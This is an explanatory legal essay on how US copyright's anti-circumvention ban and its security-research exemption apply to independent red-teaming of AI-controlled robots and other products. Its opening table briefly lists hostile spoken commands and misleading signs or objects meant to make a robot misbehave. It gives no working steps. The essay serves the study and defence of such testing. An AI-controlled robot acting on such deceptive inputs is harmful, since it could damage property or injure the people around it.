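# Legal safe harbors for independent testing of robots and other AI-controlled products

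## What testers do to a robot, and why copyright law is involved

A legal safe harbor is a rule that protects people from a specific kind of liability if they meet certain conditions. The safe harbors discussed here would cover independent testers, who look for flaws in a product without working for its maker or taking the maker's direction. Much of this testing is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. The products are embodied AI systems, such as home robots and self-driving cars, in which an AI model controls the machine's physical actions.

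In the United States, testing a robot can be illegal even if the tester owns it. One obstacle is copyright law, which forbids breaking digital locks on software. Since 2015, a temporary exemption has protected some security research on cars, medical devices and consumer goods from that ban. Whether the exemption covers a test depends on what the tester does and to which part of the machine.

### The parts of a home robot

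A robot that tidies a living room and loads the dishwasher, for example, has motors, joints, a gripper, cameras, microphones and force sensors. Its control software turns a command such as "move the gripper ten centimeters left" into currents for particular motors, and may also cap the robot's speed and force.

The AI model uses the camera images and the owner's spoken request to pick the robot's next action. The model can be onboard, running on the robot itself, or hosted, running on the maker's servers and reached over a network. A maker can also combine a small onboard model for quick reactions with a larger hosted one for planning. The robot's link to the maker's servers can carry software updates, account logins, usage logs and video from inside the home.

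Someone who buys a robot owns the hardware and perhaps the copy of the software inside it. The maker owns the servers, so the buyer never controls a model hosted on them.

### What an independent tester does

A thorough test involves seven kinds of act, and only some of them require the tester to get past a lock.

| Act | What it involves | Does the tester break a digital lock? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the machine | Getting a robot on the open market, without the maker's help | No |
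| Reading protected software | Pulling the control software off the robot's memory chips and decrypting it to look for faults | Yes, if the maker has encrypted or locked it |
| Copying model files | Moving an onboard model to another computer, for example to run thousands of simulated trials | Yes, if the files are encrypted; the copying also raises a separate question of infringement |
| Giving hostile instructions or surroundings | Speaking deceptive commands, or placing misleading signs and objects in the robot's view | Ordinarily no, since the tester uses the robot's own microphones and cameras |
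| Probing the server link | Intercepting traffic between robot and servers, or sending the servers unexpected messages | Sometimes, if encryption or a login stands in the way |
| Running physical trials | Watching what the robot does near stairs, hot pans or a crash dummy | No |
| Publishing results and tools | Describing the flaw, and sometimes releasing the software that exposed it | No, but a separate ban covers tools for breaking locks |

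These acts depend on one another. If a printed sign makes the robot drop a glass, physical trials can show that this happens and how often. They cannot easily show whether the model misread the sign or the control software lacked a limit that should have stopped the movement. To find that out, the tester has to examine the model and the software, which involves copyright law. Other acts on the list raise issues under other law, chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and the product's contract terms.

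### Why a robot's software is a copyrighted work

Copyright law covers the software in robots because Congress protected computer programs in general, not through a special rule for robots. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Software-Enabled Consumer Products Study* (2015), the Copyright Act of 1976 did not list programs among protected works, but its legislative record makes plain that Congress meant to protect them as literary works, the same category as novels. In 1980 Congress added a definition of computer programs. The protection is the same whether a program runs on an office computer or inside a refrigerator.

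Robots came up once, in 1990, when Congress restricted the commercial rental of software. Representative Mike Synar said at a hearing that nobody intended the bill to reach "a program which drives a mechanized robot" or one that runs a microwave. Congress then wrote an exception for programs that are embodied in a machine and that users cannot copy during its ordinary operation. The exception lifted only the rental restriction, so these programs remained under copyright.

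Copyright in a robot's software has limits that help testers. It covers the code as written, but not the underlying method. It gives little or no protection to code that has to be written a certain way for the hardware to work, or that is the only practical way to do a task. Fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as research and criticism, has also protected people who reverse-engineer software. The U.S. Copyright Office pointed to *Sega v. Accolade*, in which a federal appeals court found it fair to copy a game console's program to work out how to make compatible games. A tester who copies a robot's control software to study it can make a similar argument.

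Another provision, section 117, lets "the owner of a copy" of a program make the copies needed to run it. Courts have disagreed about whether the buyer of a device owns the copy inside it or only holds a license. The copyright status of an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is even less certain, because US copyright requires a human author. But a lock that covers the weights will often cover ordinary code as well, and then uncertainty about the weights does little to help the tester.

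### The ban on getting past digital locks

Fair use might resolve the question of infringement, but section 1201 of the copyright statute adds a separate prohibition. Congress passed it in 1998, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, to encourage copyright owners to release their works in digital form. Its core provision, section 1201(a)(1), reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to software or any other copyrighted work.

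A technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as encryption or a password, is usually called an access control. Circumvention means getting past the lock without the copyright owner's authority. The statute's broad definition covers descrambling, decrypting, or any other way "to avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the lock. The U.S. Copyright Office's guide *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026) separates access controls from copy controls, which only stop people from copying or otherwise using a work in ways the owner may forbid. Getting past a lock that is only a copy control is lawful in itself, though the copying that follows may infringe copyright. This distinction rarely helps a tester, because one lock often controls both access and copying. For example, encryption on a robot's control software keeps people from reading it and from making a usable copy.

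A tester can violate section 1201(a)(1) just by getting past the lock, even if everything the tester does afterwards is lawful. Decrypting the software, reading it and deleting it can be enough. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the circumvention must be linked to copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit required some link in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a dispute over garage door openers. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). A careful tester has to plan for the Ninth Circuit's stricter reading.

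Congress wrote the ban with films, music and books in mind. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2015), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, observed that the ban affects many consumer activities that "have little to do with the consumption of creative content." The statute has permanent exemptions, but the Register judged the one for security testing not "sufficiently robust" for a world of connected devices.

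The penalties are civil and criminal. Anyone injured by a violation may sue for either actual damages plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. A tester who decrypts the software on 40 robots would face between $8,000 and $100,000 in statutory damages if a court counted each robot as a separate act. The court may triple the award against someone who violates the section again within three years of losing an earlier case. It may also impound the robot during the lawsuit, order its destruction at the end, and issue injunctions, but not impose a prior restraint on protected speech. Judges can reduce or cancel damages for violators who prove they had no reason to think they were breaking the law, which would be hard for a professional security researcher to prove.

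Criminal liability also requires that the violator act willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offense carries a fine of up to $500,000, up to five years in prison, or both. For later offenses, the limits rise to $1,000,000 and ten years. The criminal provision exempts nonprofit educational institutions but does not mention their staff. A paid consultant faces more criminal risk than an unpaid hobbyist, since a prosecutor could present the fee as the financial gain.

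### How the Copyright Office considers exemptions

Congress expected that the ban might block some lawful uses, so it created a rulemaking, held every three years, in which the Copyright Office recommends temporary exemptions from section 1201(a)(1). The final rule in the Federal Register (2024) calls this process a "fail-safe" mechanism. The Copyright Office completed the first round in 2000, according to its *2018 Section 1201 Acting Registers Recommendation* (2018).

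The most recent completed round began on June 8, 2023, when the U.S. Copyright Office published a notice asking for petitions. The Office received eleven petitions for new or expanded exemptions, which it sorted into seven classes, and thirty-eight petitions to renew existing exemptions, which go through a quicker procedure. A petition for a new exemption can be a short, plain statement, according to the Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current round. It helps if the petitioner identifies the works, the devices, the purposes, the users and the barriers they face.

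The Office next collected evidence in three rounds of written comments. Supporters had until December 22, 2023 to make their full legal and factual case. Opponents answered by February 20, 2024, and supporters replied by March 19, without raising new issues or evidence. The Office then held three days of hearings over Zoom in April, where 41 people spoke for 19 groups, and sent follow-up questions about two of the classes.

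Before making a recommendation, the Register must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises on communications policy. NTIA sent its written views on September 24, 2024. The Register must report those views but doesn't have to follow them. The Register then sends the recommendation and proposed regulatory text to the Librarian of Congress, who adopts the final rule. The Librarian did so on October 28, 2024, more than sixteen months after the first notice.

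The next round is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets deadlines of December 7, 2026, for supporters' evidence; February 22, 2027, for opposition; and March 22, 2027, for replies. Exemptions renewed in this round will last from October 2027 to October 2030.

To win an exemption, supporters must identify a particular class of copyrighted works and a non-infringing use of them. They must also show that the ban on circumvention is harming people's ability to use the works that way, or is likely to in the next three years. Supporters bear the burden of proof, and the Federal Register gives the standard as "more likely than not," the ordinary standard in civil cases.

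The requirement about cause limits which testers an exemption can help. If a university team wants to test a home robot's planning and finds its control software encrypted, the ban is preventing a use that is probably fair, so the team has a case for an exemption. But if the planning model runs on the maker's servers and the maker has closed the team's account, an exemption would not reopen it, because the rulemaking has no power over the maker's control of its own servers.

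The Librarian must also examine five factors:

1. the availability for use of copyrighted works;
2. the availability of works for nonprofit archival, preservation and educational purposes;
3. the effect of the ban on criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship or research;
4. the effect of circumvention on the market for, or value of, copyrighted works;
5. any other factors the Librarian considers appropriate.

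The factors most relevant to robot testing are research and market value. A paper on a robot's flaws is no substitute for the robot's software, although a maker might fear that decrypted code will reach competitors. The last factor is open-ended and leaves room for concerns unrelated to copyright. The Office may also narrow a class by the kind of use or user, so an exemption for computer programs can be limited to good-faith security research on particular devices.

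### A safe harbor and three things that resemble it

An exemption granted through this process is a safe harbor in the strict sense. The statute provides that the prohibition "shall not apply" to the users and works the exemption covers. Testers can read the conditions before they start, and they don't need anyone's consent. The exemption covers only liability under section 1201(a)(1), so it is no defense to a claim under any other provision of copyright law or under the CFAA.

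A maker's permission can have the same practical effect, because bypassing a protection is circumvention only if it is done without the copyright owner's authority. But the maker chooses whom to permit and on what terms, and may refuse the testers most likely to embarrass it. The maker also can't give permission for software it has no rights over. If a supplier owns the robot's vision software and has encrypted it separately, the tester may need the supplier's consent too.

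A tester who relies on a defense at trial, such as fair use against an infringement claim, acts first, gets sued, and then asks a judge to weigh the circumstances. A tester who relies on a safe harbor may also end up in court, and may have to show that the work met the safe harbor's conditions. But because those conditions are written down, a lawyer can assess in advance whether the work meets them with more confidence than they can predict the outcome of a fair use case.

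Prosecutors sometimes promise not to charge people who do certain kinds of research. Such a promise removes much of the fear of prison, but the office that made it can usually withdraw it, and other prosecutors don't have to follow it. It also doesn't stop a robot maker from suing a tester for damages and an injunction under section 1203 of the copyright statute.

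## How car and medical device researchers won an exemption in 2015

The security research exemption grew out of three proposals in the 2015 rulemaking. The Librarian of Congress had allowed security research twice before, on copy-protected music CDs in 2006 and on PC video games in 2010, but both exemptions focused on flaws in the access controls themselves. The 2015 petitioners wanted to study all the software that access controls protected in cars, pacemakers and potentially every other machine.

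### Three proposals and their opponents

The broadest proposal, Class 25, covered good-faith research on software in all kinds of systems and devices. It came from two petitions, one by the computer scientist Matthew Green and one by Steven Bellovin and four other academics. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, proposed Class 22, for research on the safety and security of cars, trucks and farm machinery. The Medical Device Research Coalition, a group of patients and researchers, proposed what became Class 27A. That class covered devices implanted wholly or partly in the body, such as pacemakers and insulin pumps, and the portable or home monitors that receive their data.

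In its 2015 recommendation, the U.S. Copyright Office used "security research" broadly, to include the search for errors that make a device malfunction even if no intruder could exploit them. The Register analyzed the three proposed classes together because Class 25 was broad enough to include the other two. Some of the same parties also opposed more than one class.

| Proposal | Who opposed it | Main objections |
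|---|---|---|
| Class 25: all software | The software industry groups BSA and SIIA; General Motors (GM); the Auto Alliance; the Intellectual Property Owners Association; the medical technology groups AdvaMed, LifeScience Alley and MDISS | Too broad to tell which uses were lawful; would reach critical systems such as nuclear plants; early publication of flaws would help criminals |
| Class 22: vehicles | GM; John Deere; the Auto Alliance; Global Automakers; the equipment makers' association MEMA | Altered software could disable safety systems or break emissions rules; buyers would distrust used cars; makers already worked with outside researchers |
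| Class 27A: implanted devices | AdvaMed; LifeScience Alley; the Intellectual Property Owners Association; the National Association of Manufacturers; an individual, Jay Schulman | No proof that the law had stopped any research; publicity could scare patients away from treatment; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already oversaw device security |

### Why the research was probably lawful in itself

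Supporters first had to show that the research would not infringe copyright. They relied mainly on fair use, which courts judge on four factors. BSA and AdvaMed did not analyze the factors one by one for Class 25, but GM argued all four.

The first factor is the purpose of the use. GM said that publishing how a car's computers work would tempt even well-meaning owners to tamper with them. The Register answered that copying a program to test it serves a new purpose, and that the results contribute to scholarship and criticism, which the fair use statute lists as favored purposes.

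The second factor is the nature of the work. GM called vehicle software highly creative, but the Register thought code that runs a device was mostly functional, which favored the researchers. The third factor is how much of the work the user takes. Researchers admitted that they usually copy the whole program, but the Register gave this factor little weight because courts have accepted complete copying by people who could not otherwise examine the functional parts.

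The dispute over the fourth fair use factor, market harm, matters most to anyone who tests products. GM predicted that published flaws would lower the value of its software and discourage investment in new code. But a researcher buys the device, and a research copy doesn't replace a sale. Any remaining harm comes from criticism, and the Supreme Court held in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) that copyright does not protect owners from that kind of harm. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the makers were largely worried about bad publicity before they had fixed the flaw. By the same reasoning, if an accurate report made a robot maker's sales collapse, the loss would not count against fair use.

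The Register also let researchers into parts of the car that were off limits to people doing repairs. A separate exemption for vehicle repair, adopted in the same round, left out entertainment systems and telematics, the wireless systems that track a car's location and call for roadside help. Makers feared that owners would use repair as a pretext to get free music or subscriptions. The Register found a strong need to include both systems in the exemption for security research, because earlier researchers had gained access to a car's systems through its Bluetooth and cellular connections and locked its brakes remotely.

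EFF had a second argument for vehicles, based on section 117, which protects only people who own their copy of the program. Two appeals courts had set different tests for who counts as an owner. In *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005), the Second Circuit asked whether the person has enough of an owner's powers, considering, for example, whether they paid a substantial amount for the copy, keep it on their own property and may destroy it at any time. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a user is a licensee rather than an owner if the copyright holder calls the deal a license, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable limits on use.

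Car owners had a strong case under both tests because makers had not written licenses for most of the software. A GM witness testified that licensing the many control units in a vehicle would be very difficult, if not impossible. The Register concluded that many owners probably owned their copies, apart from some entertainment and telematics software. She also accepted that copying a program onto another computer for analysis is often an "essential step" in using it, as section 117 requires. EFF had conceded, however, that nobody needs such a copy to drive the car.

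Section 117 is a weaker basis than fair use for testing robots. A maker can put a license in the robot's setup screens that meets all three *Vernor* conditions, and a tester in California would then have to rely on fair use. The Register expressed no view on section 117 for medical devices or for software in general, because supporters of those classes had not raised it.

### Why the permanent exemptions fell short

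Opponents said that Congress had already dealt with research in the permanent exemptions to section 1201, and that only Congress should change them. One test of whether those exemptions were adequate is the case of a researcher who buys an insulin pump, decrypts its software, discovers that it sometimes miscalculates the dose, and wants to publish the finding.

Section 1201(f) permits circumvention for reverse engineering only when the "sole purpose" is to find out what another program needs to work with the locked one. It does not cover the pump researcher, who is not writing a compatible program.

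Section 1201(g) covers research that advances knowledge of encryption or helps develop encryption products, and the researcher must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. The dosing error has nothing to do with encryption, even though the researcher had to break encryption to find it. Supporters added that asking for permission can prompt a legal threat.

Section 1201(j), on security testing, comes closest. It lets a person access "a computer, computer system, or computer network" to test for security flaws if the owner or operator authorizes it and the testing breaks no other law. A court must also consider whether the tester used the results solely to promote the owner's or operator's security or shared them directly with the developer, and whether the tester's handling of the results facilitated infringement or other violations of law.

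The U.S. Copyright Office gave three reasons why this was not enough:

- Congress seemed to have had firewalls and antivirus software in mind, so the provision might not cover someone who studies a program inside a car or medical device. The Register had raised the same doubt in 2006 and 2010.
- It can be hard to identify the owner whose authorization the tester needs, or to get that authorization.
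- Researchers want to advance knowledge in their field, so they don't work "solely" for one owner's security, and they can't always tell which developer to inform.

The second reason is weak for the pump, because the provision requires consent from the computer's owner, not the copyright owner, and the researcher bought the pump. The third is much stronger, because a published paper is meant to help every patient with the same model of pump.

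The Register found that the permanent exemptions did not "unambiguously" permit all of this kind of research, and that the uncertainty justified considering a new exemption. She did not decide that section 1201(j) excludes such research, so a tester who fails to meet a condition of the temporary exemption can still try to rely on section 1201(j).

### The evidence that locks had held research back

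Supporters also had to prove that the ban was hindering research, which they did mostly with testimony. Charlie Miller, a vehicle security researcher, said he knew of others who stayed out of the field for fear of section 1201. Jay Radcliffe, who studied insulin pumps, took legal advice and confined his work to the parts of devices that had no lock. The computer scientist Salvatore Stolfo said he had weakened his research proposals to government funders because of the law.

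Opponents replied that researchers could work with the makers. BSA said its members offered rewards for reported flaws, and GM said it hired outside testers. But a company that authorizes research may want control over what the researchers publish. Bellovin testified that his university barred him from accepting a grant that let the funder or another outside party block publication.

GM also attacked the examples of legal threats. Green had cited a case in which Texas Instruments contacted researchers' universities to try to stop the researchers from disclosing a flaw in one of its data tags, but Green admitted that the attempt failed. The Auto Alliance called independent research on cars a "growth business." The ban had not stopped the field, but published work comes from researchers who went ahead, so it is weak evidence about how many others were deterred. Nobody had counted the abandoned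 projects, so the size of the effect was unknown. The Register needed only to find that harm was more likely than not, and she pointed to substantial evidence that legal uncertainty discouraged universities and government bodies from funding security research.

The case for medical devices depended on a forecast that more of them would have locks. Earlier researchers had rarely run into section 1201 because few implanted devices had locks. In 2014, however, the FDA issued guidance that encouraged makers to add passwords, code authentication and encryption. As makers followed this safety advice, more independent safety research would become legally risky. The National Association of Manufacturers objected that this was only an inference about the next three years, but the U.S. Copyright Office found clear evidence that makers had already begun adding locks.

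Supporters of Class 25 did not explain how the ban was hindering research on critical infrastructure, or why researchers couldn't do that work with the operator's permission. Bellovin's petition mentioned nuclear power plants, electricity grids and air traffic control, but the supporters' later filings concentrated on products such as webcams, smoke alarms and a Wi-Fi voicemail device for children that strangers could hack. The supporters also showed a need to examine voting machines.

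### What the regulators said

In May 2015 the Copyright Office wrote to the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the FDA about the proposals. All three replied with significant reservations.

The EPA opposed the vehicle exemption outright. It was already acting against companies that sold equipment for defeating emissions controls, and it thought this would be more effective if breaking the locks stayed illegal. The Department of Transportation saw some benefit in published research, but worried that researchers might not appreciate the safety consequences of their work or how long a repair takes to reach every car on the road. It suggested limiting disclosure or giving manufacturers enough time to respond before researchers went public.

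The FDA said regulators would struggle to tell good-faith researchers from malicious ones. It also feared that an exemption would confuse manufacturers, because it had just told them to keep outsiders from manipulating their software. Its most specific request was that the rule distinguish bench testing, on a device that no patient is using or ever will use, from testing on devices in clinical use.

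NTIA, the Commerce Department's adviser on communications policy, instead supported an exemption for all computer programs on any device, with a reminder that other laws still applied. In its letter to the Register, NTIA (2015) complained that debates about medical safety and vehicle emissions had taken over much of the proceeding. It also objected to makers using section 1201 to defend locks they had installed for reasons unrelated to copyright, which it called a "fundamental misuse" of the law.

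### The compromises

The Register found that three of the five statutory factors favored an exemption and gave research the most weight. She judged market value neutral or slightly favorable. The open-ended fifth factor weighed against the exemption because of the regulators' concerns. She recommended a limited exemption.

The exemption's first limit was that it covered only three kinds of device: machines designed primarily for individual consumers (including voting machines), motorized land vehicles, and implanted medical devices with their personal monitoring systems. Later rulemakings changed this list. If the same program ran on both a consumer device and an industrial one, a researcher could study it only on the consumer device. The Register also required that the research comply with all other laws, take place in a controlled environment, and involve no medical device that patients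 were using or would use.

The second limit was that researchers had to wait twelve months before breaking locks under the exemption, so that other agencies could prepare. The exemption took effect on October 28, 2015 and lasted three years, so researchers lost the first year. The delay did not apply to voting machines, because nobody had raised public safety concerns about them and a presidential election was approaching.

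The statute does not mention delays. The Register reasoned that if the Librarian can refuse an exemption over safety concerns, the Librarian can also take the milder step of postponing it. NTIA had found nothing in the legislative history to support a delay. It also noted that supporters have to petition about a year before the next round ends, so a long delay would leave little experience for judging the exemption. The reason for not delaying the exemption for voting machines would seem to apply equally to webcams, but the exemption for webcams was still delayed.

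The hardest question was whether researchers should have to tell the maker about a flaw before publishing it. BSA observed that in every example the supporters gave, the researchers had told the company first. It feared that without such a rule, researchers would decide for themselves to publish before a fix existed. GM doubted that advance notice would be enough, because many car owners ignore recalls. The Intellectual Property Owners Association noted that a patient may live with the same implant for 15 years.

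Researchers disagreed about whether the exemption should include a disclosure rule. Some opposed any requirement, arguing that companies ignore flaws if they can control when the public hears of them. Others would accept a flexible standard, and several suggested following the International Organization for Standardization's disclosure standards. Green argued that a mandatory waiting period would restrict speech protected by the First Amendment. GM agreed that a disclosure rule could raise constitutional issues, though it thought the protection for this kind of speech was limited. The opponents didn't want the Office to endorse specific practices either, and preferred the looser list of considerations in section 1201(j).

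The U.S. Copyright Office declined to write an express rule on disclosure. Instead, the exemption required researchers to use their findings "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of device or its users. The Register of Copyrights added that irresponsible disclosure would put the research outside the exemption, but she did not define irresponsible disclosure.

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in a smart lock, hears nothing for ten days and then publishes. The researcher can argue that publishing lets owners protect themselves, and the maker can argue that it helps burglars find vulnerable homes. A fixed waiting period would have settled the matter in advance, but it would have forced researchers to keep quiet about flaws that criminals were already using. The compromise let researchers choose when to publish, but a court could later disagree with their choice.

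### Should a copyright proceeding weigh physical safety?

NTIA and the researchers thought safety should carry little weight in a copyright proceeding. Congress gave the rulemaking to the Copyright Office because of its expertise in copyright, and the Office has no staff to judge the safety of brakes or pacemakers. NTIA quoted the Register's 2010 statement that the rulemaking was limited to adverse effects on noninfringing uses. Other agencies could deal with dangerous conduct under their own laws.

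The Register conceded that these concerns had little connection to copyright, but she thought they were too serious to ignore. The open-ended fifth factor and past practice both support her. NTIA acknowledged that competition and telecommunications policy had influenced earlier exemptions for unlocking cellphones, and it's hard to see why concerns outside copyright should count only when they favor an exemption. The researchers had relied on safety too, with EFF saying that its proposal would save lives.

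The Department of Transportation added an argument for the Register's side in its comments on the vehicle repair proposal. Federal vehicle safety law forbids only manufacturers, distributors, dealers and repair businesses from disabling certain safety equipment, and many safety-critical functions fall outside the federal standards. NTIA was therefore too optimistic that other regulators would deal with the danger, at least when private individuals alter their own cars.

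Even so, section 1201 is a poor substitute for the missing safety law. It applies only if the maker locked the software, however dangerous the test is. A reckless brake test on a public road doesn't violate section 1201 if the researcher breaks no lock, but decrypting the same car's software on a workbench does. Refusing an exemption for safety reasons would therefore stop the harmless workbench test and leave the reckless road test to other laws.

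Conditions on how people carry out the research are easier to justify, because they separate safe tests from dangerous ones. At the hearings, the supporters all agreed that nobody should test live systems, such as cars in ordinary use or implants inside patients. The FDA's distinction between bench testing and clinical use also separated safe tests from dangerous ones, but the twelve-month delay held back careful and careless researchers alike.

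### What later testers could rely on

The decision did not bind later rulemakings. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's final rule, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2015), supporters had to prove their case afresh in each round, though they could do so by showing that the conditions behind an earlier exemption still existed. Courts don't have to follow the Register's view of fair use either. The decision was valuable for its reasoning, which later petitioners could cite.

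The most important step was to protect research on flaws in the software behind locks, as well as flaws in the locks themselves. The Register saw no "legal or logical reason" to treat the two differently. She also accepted that independent research is worth protecting even where makers run their own testing programs. Opponents, however, gained a precedent for raising physical safety in a copyright proceeding and for asking the Librarian to postpone an exemption.

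The Register did not decide how far the First Amendment limits disclosure rules. She left critical infrastructure out of the exemption because supporters had offered too little evidence, without ruling that research on it was too dangerous to allow. The exemption's wording also left room for dispute about its purpose. Her recommendation counted looking for ordinary malfunctions as security research, but the exemption defined the term as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability."

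The exemption also left out databases and covered only computer programs. Some petitioners had asked to include databases, but the U.S. Copyright Office said that they are distinct from programs and that nobody had shown a need to access them. The law defines a program as a set of instructions that a computer uses to bring about a result. A robot's control software easily fits that definition. The weights of its AI model are harder to classify, and the Register's 2015 analysis of security research did not address AI models.

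## Which devices, testers and purposes the exemption covers

Since 2015 the security research exemption has grown from three kinds of device to every machine that runs software. The current text, as printed in the Federal Register in October 2024, is paragraph (b)(18) of 37 C.F.R. 201.40, the regulation that lists the temporary exemptions. It applies to computer programs, and a tester who breaks a lock on one must meet five conditions:

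1. The tester breaks the lock on a "lawfully acquired device or machine" that runs the program, or on a computer, computer system or network "with the authorization of the owner or operator."
2. The tester does so "solely for the purpose of good-faith security research," which means testing for, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability."
3. The tester works in an environment designed to avoid harm to people.
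4. The tester uses the findings "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of machine or of the people who use it.
5. The tester does not use or keep the findings in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

None of these conditions concerns the tester's job or qualifications, so a hobbyist qualifies on the same terms as a professor. Other exemptions in the same regulation limit who can use them. Only vehicle "owners and lessees" and people acting for them may break locks to get a vehicle's operating data, and only certain libraries, archives and museums may break locks to preserve old software.

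The regulation does not define most of these words. The Register explained several of them in her recommendations to the Librarian, and a court would probably give those explanations some weight. But they are not part of the regulation, and a judge could interpret the regulation differently. No court has yet applied the conditions to a robot.

| Subject | 2015 text | 2018 text | Text since 2021 |
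|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Consumer devices and voting machines; land vehicles; implanted medical devices and their monitors | Any machine | Any machine |
| Access to the machine | Lawful acquisition | Lawful acquisition, or authorization from a system's owner or operator | Same as 2018 |
| Purpose | "Solely" security research | Same | Same |
| Use of findings | "Primarily" for security or safety | Same | Same |
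| Setting | A "controlled environment" designed to avoid harm | An environment designed to avoid harm | Same as 2018 |
| Other laws | Breaking one forfeits the exemption | Same | Breaking one no longer forfeits the exemption, but the tester remains liable for it |

### How the device list disappeared

In the 2018 rulemaking, three petitions asked the Office to delete the device list. They came from Matthew Green, who had also petitioned in 2015; the computer scientists Felten and Halderman; and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group. In its comments, CDT (2018) argued that product-by-product exemptions made little sense because harmful flaws can turn up in almost any product. It added that researchers who found a vulnerability in a new kind of product would have to wait for the next rulemaking, and by then "the damage will already be done."

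The petitioners also supplied evidence that nobody had offered in 2015. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, they named systems that researchers wanted to study but the list omitted, including building controls, traffic signals, toll collection, industrial firewalls, drones and medical devices worn or used outside the body. These systems had the same kinds of lock as the listed devices, such as passwords, encryption and digital signatures. Felten and Halderman added that the list was unclear because it gave no test for when a device is "primarily designed for use by individual consumers." It would have been unclear, for example, whether a cleaning robot sold to both households and hotels qualified.

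The software group BSA and several makers of election systems objected that an exemption for all software was too broad, because Congress had wanted each exemption to cover a "narrow and focused subset" of works. The Acting Register replied that the 2015 list was limited to certain devices because there was little evidence about others, not because software was too broad a category. Limiting the exemption to security research also narrowed it.

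BSA asked why researchers couldn't get the copyright owner's permission. Halderman testified that some local governments had failed to get permission for independent tests of their voting systems, and that others had not asked because they expected a refusal. The Acting Register accepted that owners may be unwilling to allow independent testing of their software.

Safety played a much smaller part than in 2015. The transportation, environmental and drug regulators had had time to respond to the first exemption, and none of them commented on the new proposal. The Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section (CCIPS) supported ending the limit to consumer devices, pointing out that flaws in industrial equipment can endanger more people than flaws in household goods. The Acting Register agreed and said other agencies should deal with safety under their own laws.

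Most of this evidence was testimony about what researchers wanted to study, so it showed demand better than the number of projects the list had stopped, but it was enough to win the change. The new text took effect on October 28, 2018, this time without a waiting period, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2018). It extended the exemption to warehouse robots, delivery drones and surgical robots. Databases remained excluded, which could matter to someone who wants to examine a self-driving car's stored maps.

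### The changes the Office refused

The petitioners had less success with the other conditions. In 2018 and 2021, researchers asked the Office to delete the words "solely" and "primarily," the requirement of lawful acquisition, and the clause about infringement. NTIA supported most of these requests, and in 2018 it again proposed the short, broad wording it had offered in 2015.

The U.S. Copyright Office refused to change this wording because the petitioners had not shown that it was stopping lawful research. The Office thought several of the interpretations they feared were implausible, and it published explanations instead of new wording. In 2021, however, it removed the clause that made the exemption depend on obeying every other law. It gave considerable weight to the view of CCIPS, which three years earlier had opposed removing the reference to computer crime law but now supported replacing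 it with a plain warning.

An explanation in a long recommendation reassures researchers less than a change to the regulation would, and they still receive legal threats. Blaze and Bellovin (2026), in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, reported that since the last renewal software makers had threatened to sue researchers and the journalists who covered their work. One of the two petitioners had faced such threats over his research on voting systems. In a separate petition with the same title, Specter (2026), a computer scientist who tests routers, printers and other connected devices, described copyright liability as a continuing concern. The petitioners did not link the threats to particular words in the exemption, so it is unclear whether better wording would have prevented them.

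### Machines that testers buy, lease, ride in or borrow

In 2018 the Acting Register explained that "lawfully acquired" means only that the tester got the device without breaking the law. The tester does not have to own the device or its software. The U.S. Copyright Office kept the condition because its fair use analysis depended on it. The Office reasoned that the market for the software would suffer if people routinely got devices illegally.

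A home robot bought in a store or second-hand meets the condition on the plain text. Felten and Halderman feared that if the maker's contract with the first buyer banned resale, the maker could call the second buyer's acquisition unlawful. The Acting Register knew of no such dispute, and she agreed with CCIPS that the exemption should not depend on contract terms restricting how people use the hardware. By the same reasoning, a reverse-engineering ban in the robot's setup screens would not remove the exemption, although the maker could still sue for breach of contract.

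The condition is harder to apply when a maker refuses to sell to researchers and a tester gets a robot by posing as an ordinary customer. CCIPS told the Office in 2021 that the condition properly excludes devices obtained through "theft or fraud," but nobody has settled whether giving a false name on an order form is serious enough to count as fraud.

Buying the robot doesn't give the tester any right to a hosted model on the maker's servers. HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting software flaws, raised a similar problem in 2021 when it noted that researchers who study a website cannot acquire the computers behind it. The Register answered that "authorized access to the website" is enough. If an ordinary customer account counts as authorized access, many robot owners could test the hosted model under the exemption. A maker could reply that the regulation requires permission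 to break the lock, not just permission to log in. The Register's explanation favors the tester, but the regulation's text is less clear.

The wording about authorization dates from 2018, when the Office needed a rule for systems that testers can't take home, such as the controls of a large building. The permission must come from whoever owns or operates the system, not from the owner of the copyright in its software. The Acting Register relied on a comparison to door locks in the legislative history of section 1201(j), the permanent exemption for security testing. Someone who buys a lock may test it at home however they like, but needs another person's consent to test the lock on that person's door.

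Researchers objected that they cannot ask every owner for permission when they scan the whole internet for vulnerable computers. The Acting Register was not convinced that this kind of scanning bypasses any digital locks, so she saw no need to make an exception for it.

A leased warehouse robot can qualify in two ways. First, the warehouse company has lawfully acquired the robot if "acquired" includes leasing, as the Acting Register's explanation suggests. Second, the company can authorize tests as the robot's operator. The regulation requires authorization from the owner "or" the operator, so the warehouse's consent appears to be enough even if the leasing company objects. The same argument would apply to an outside tester whom the warehouse invites.

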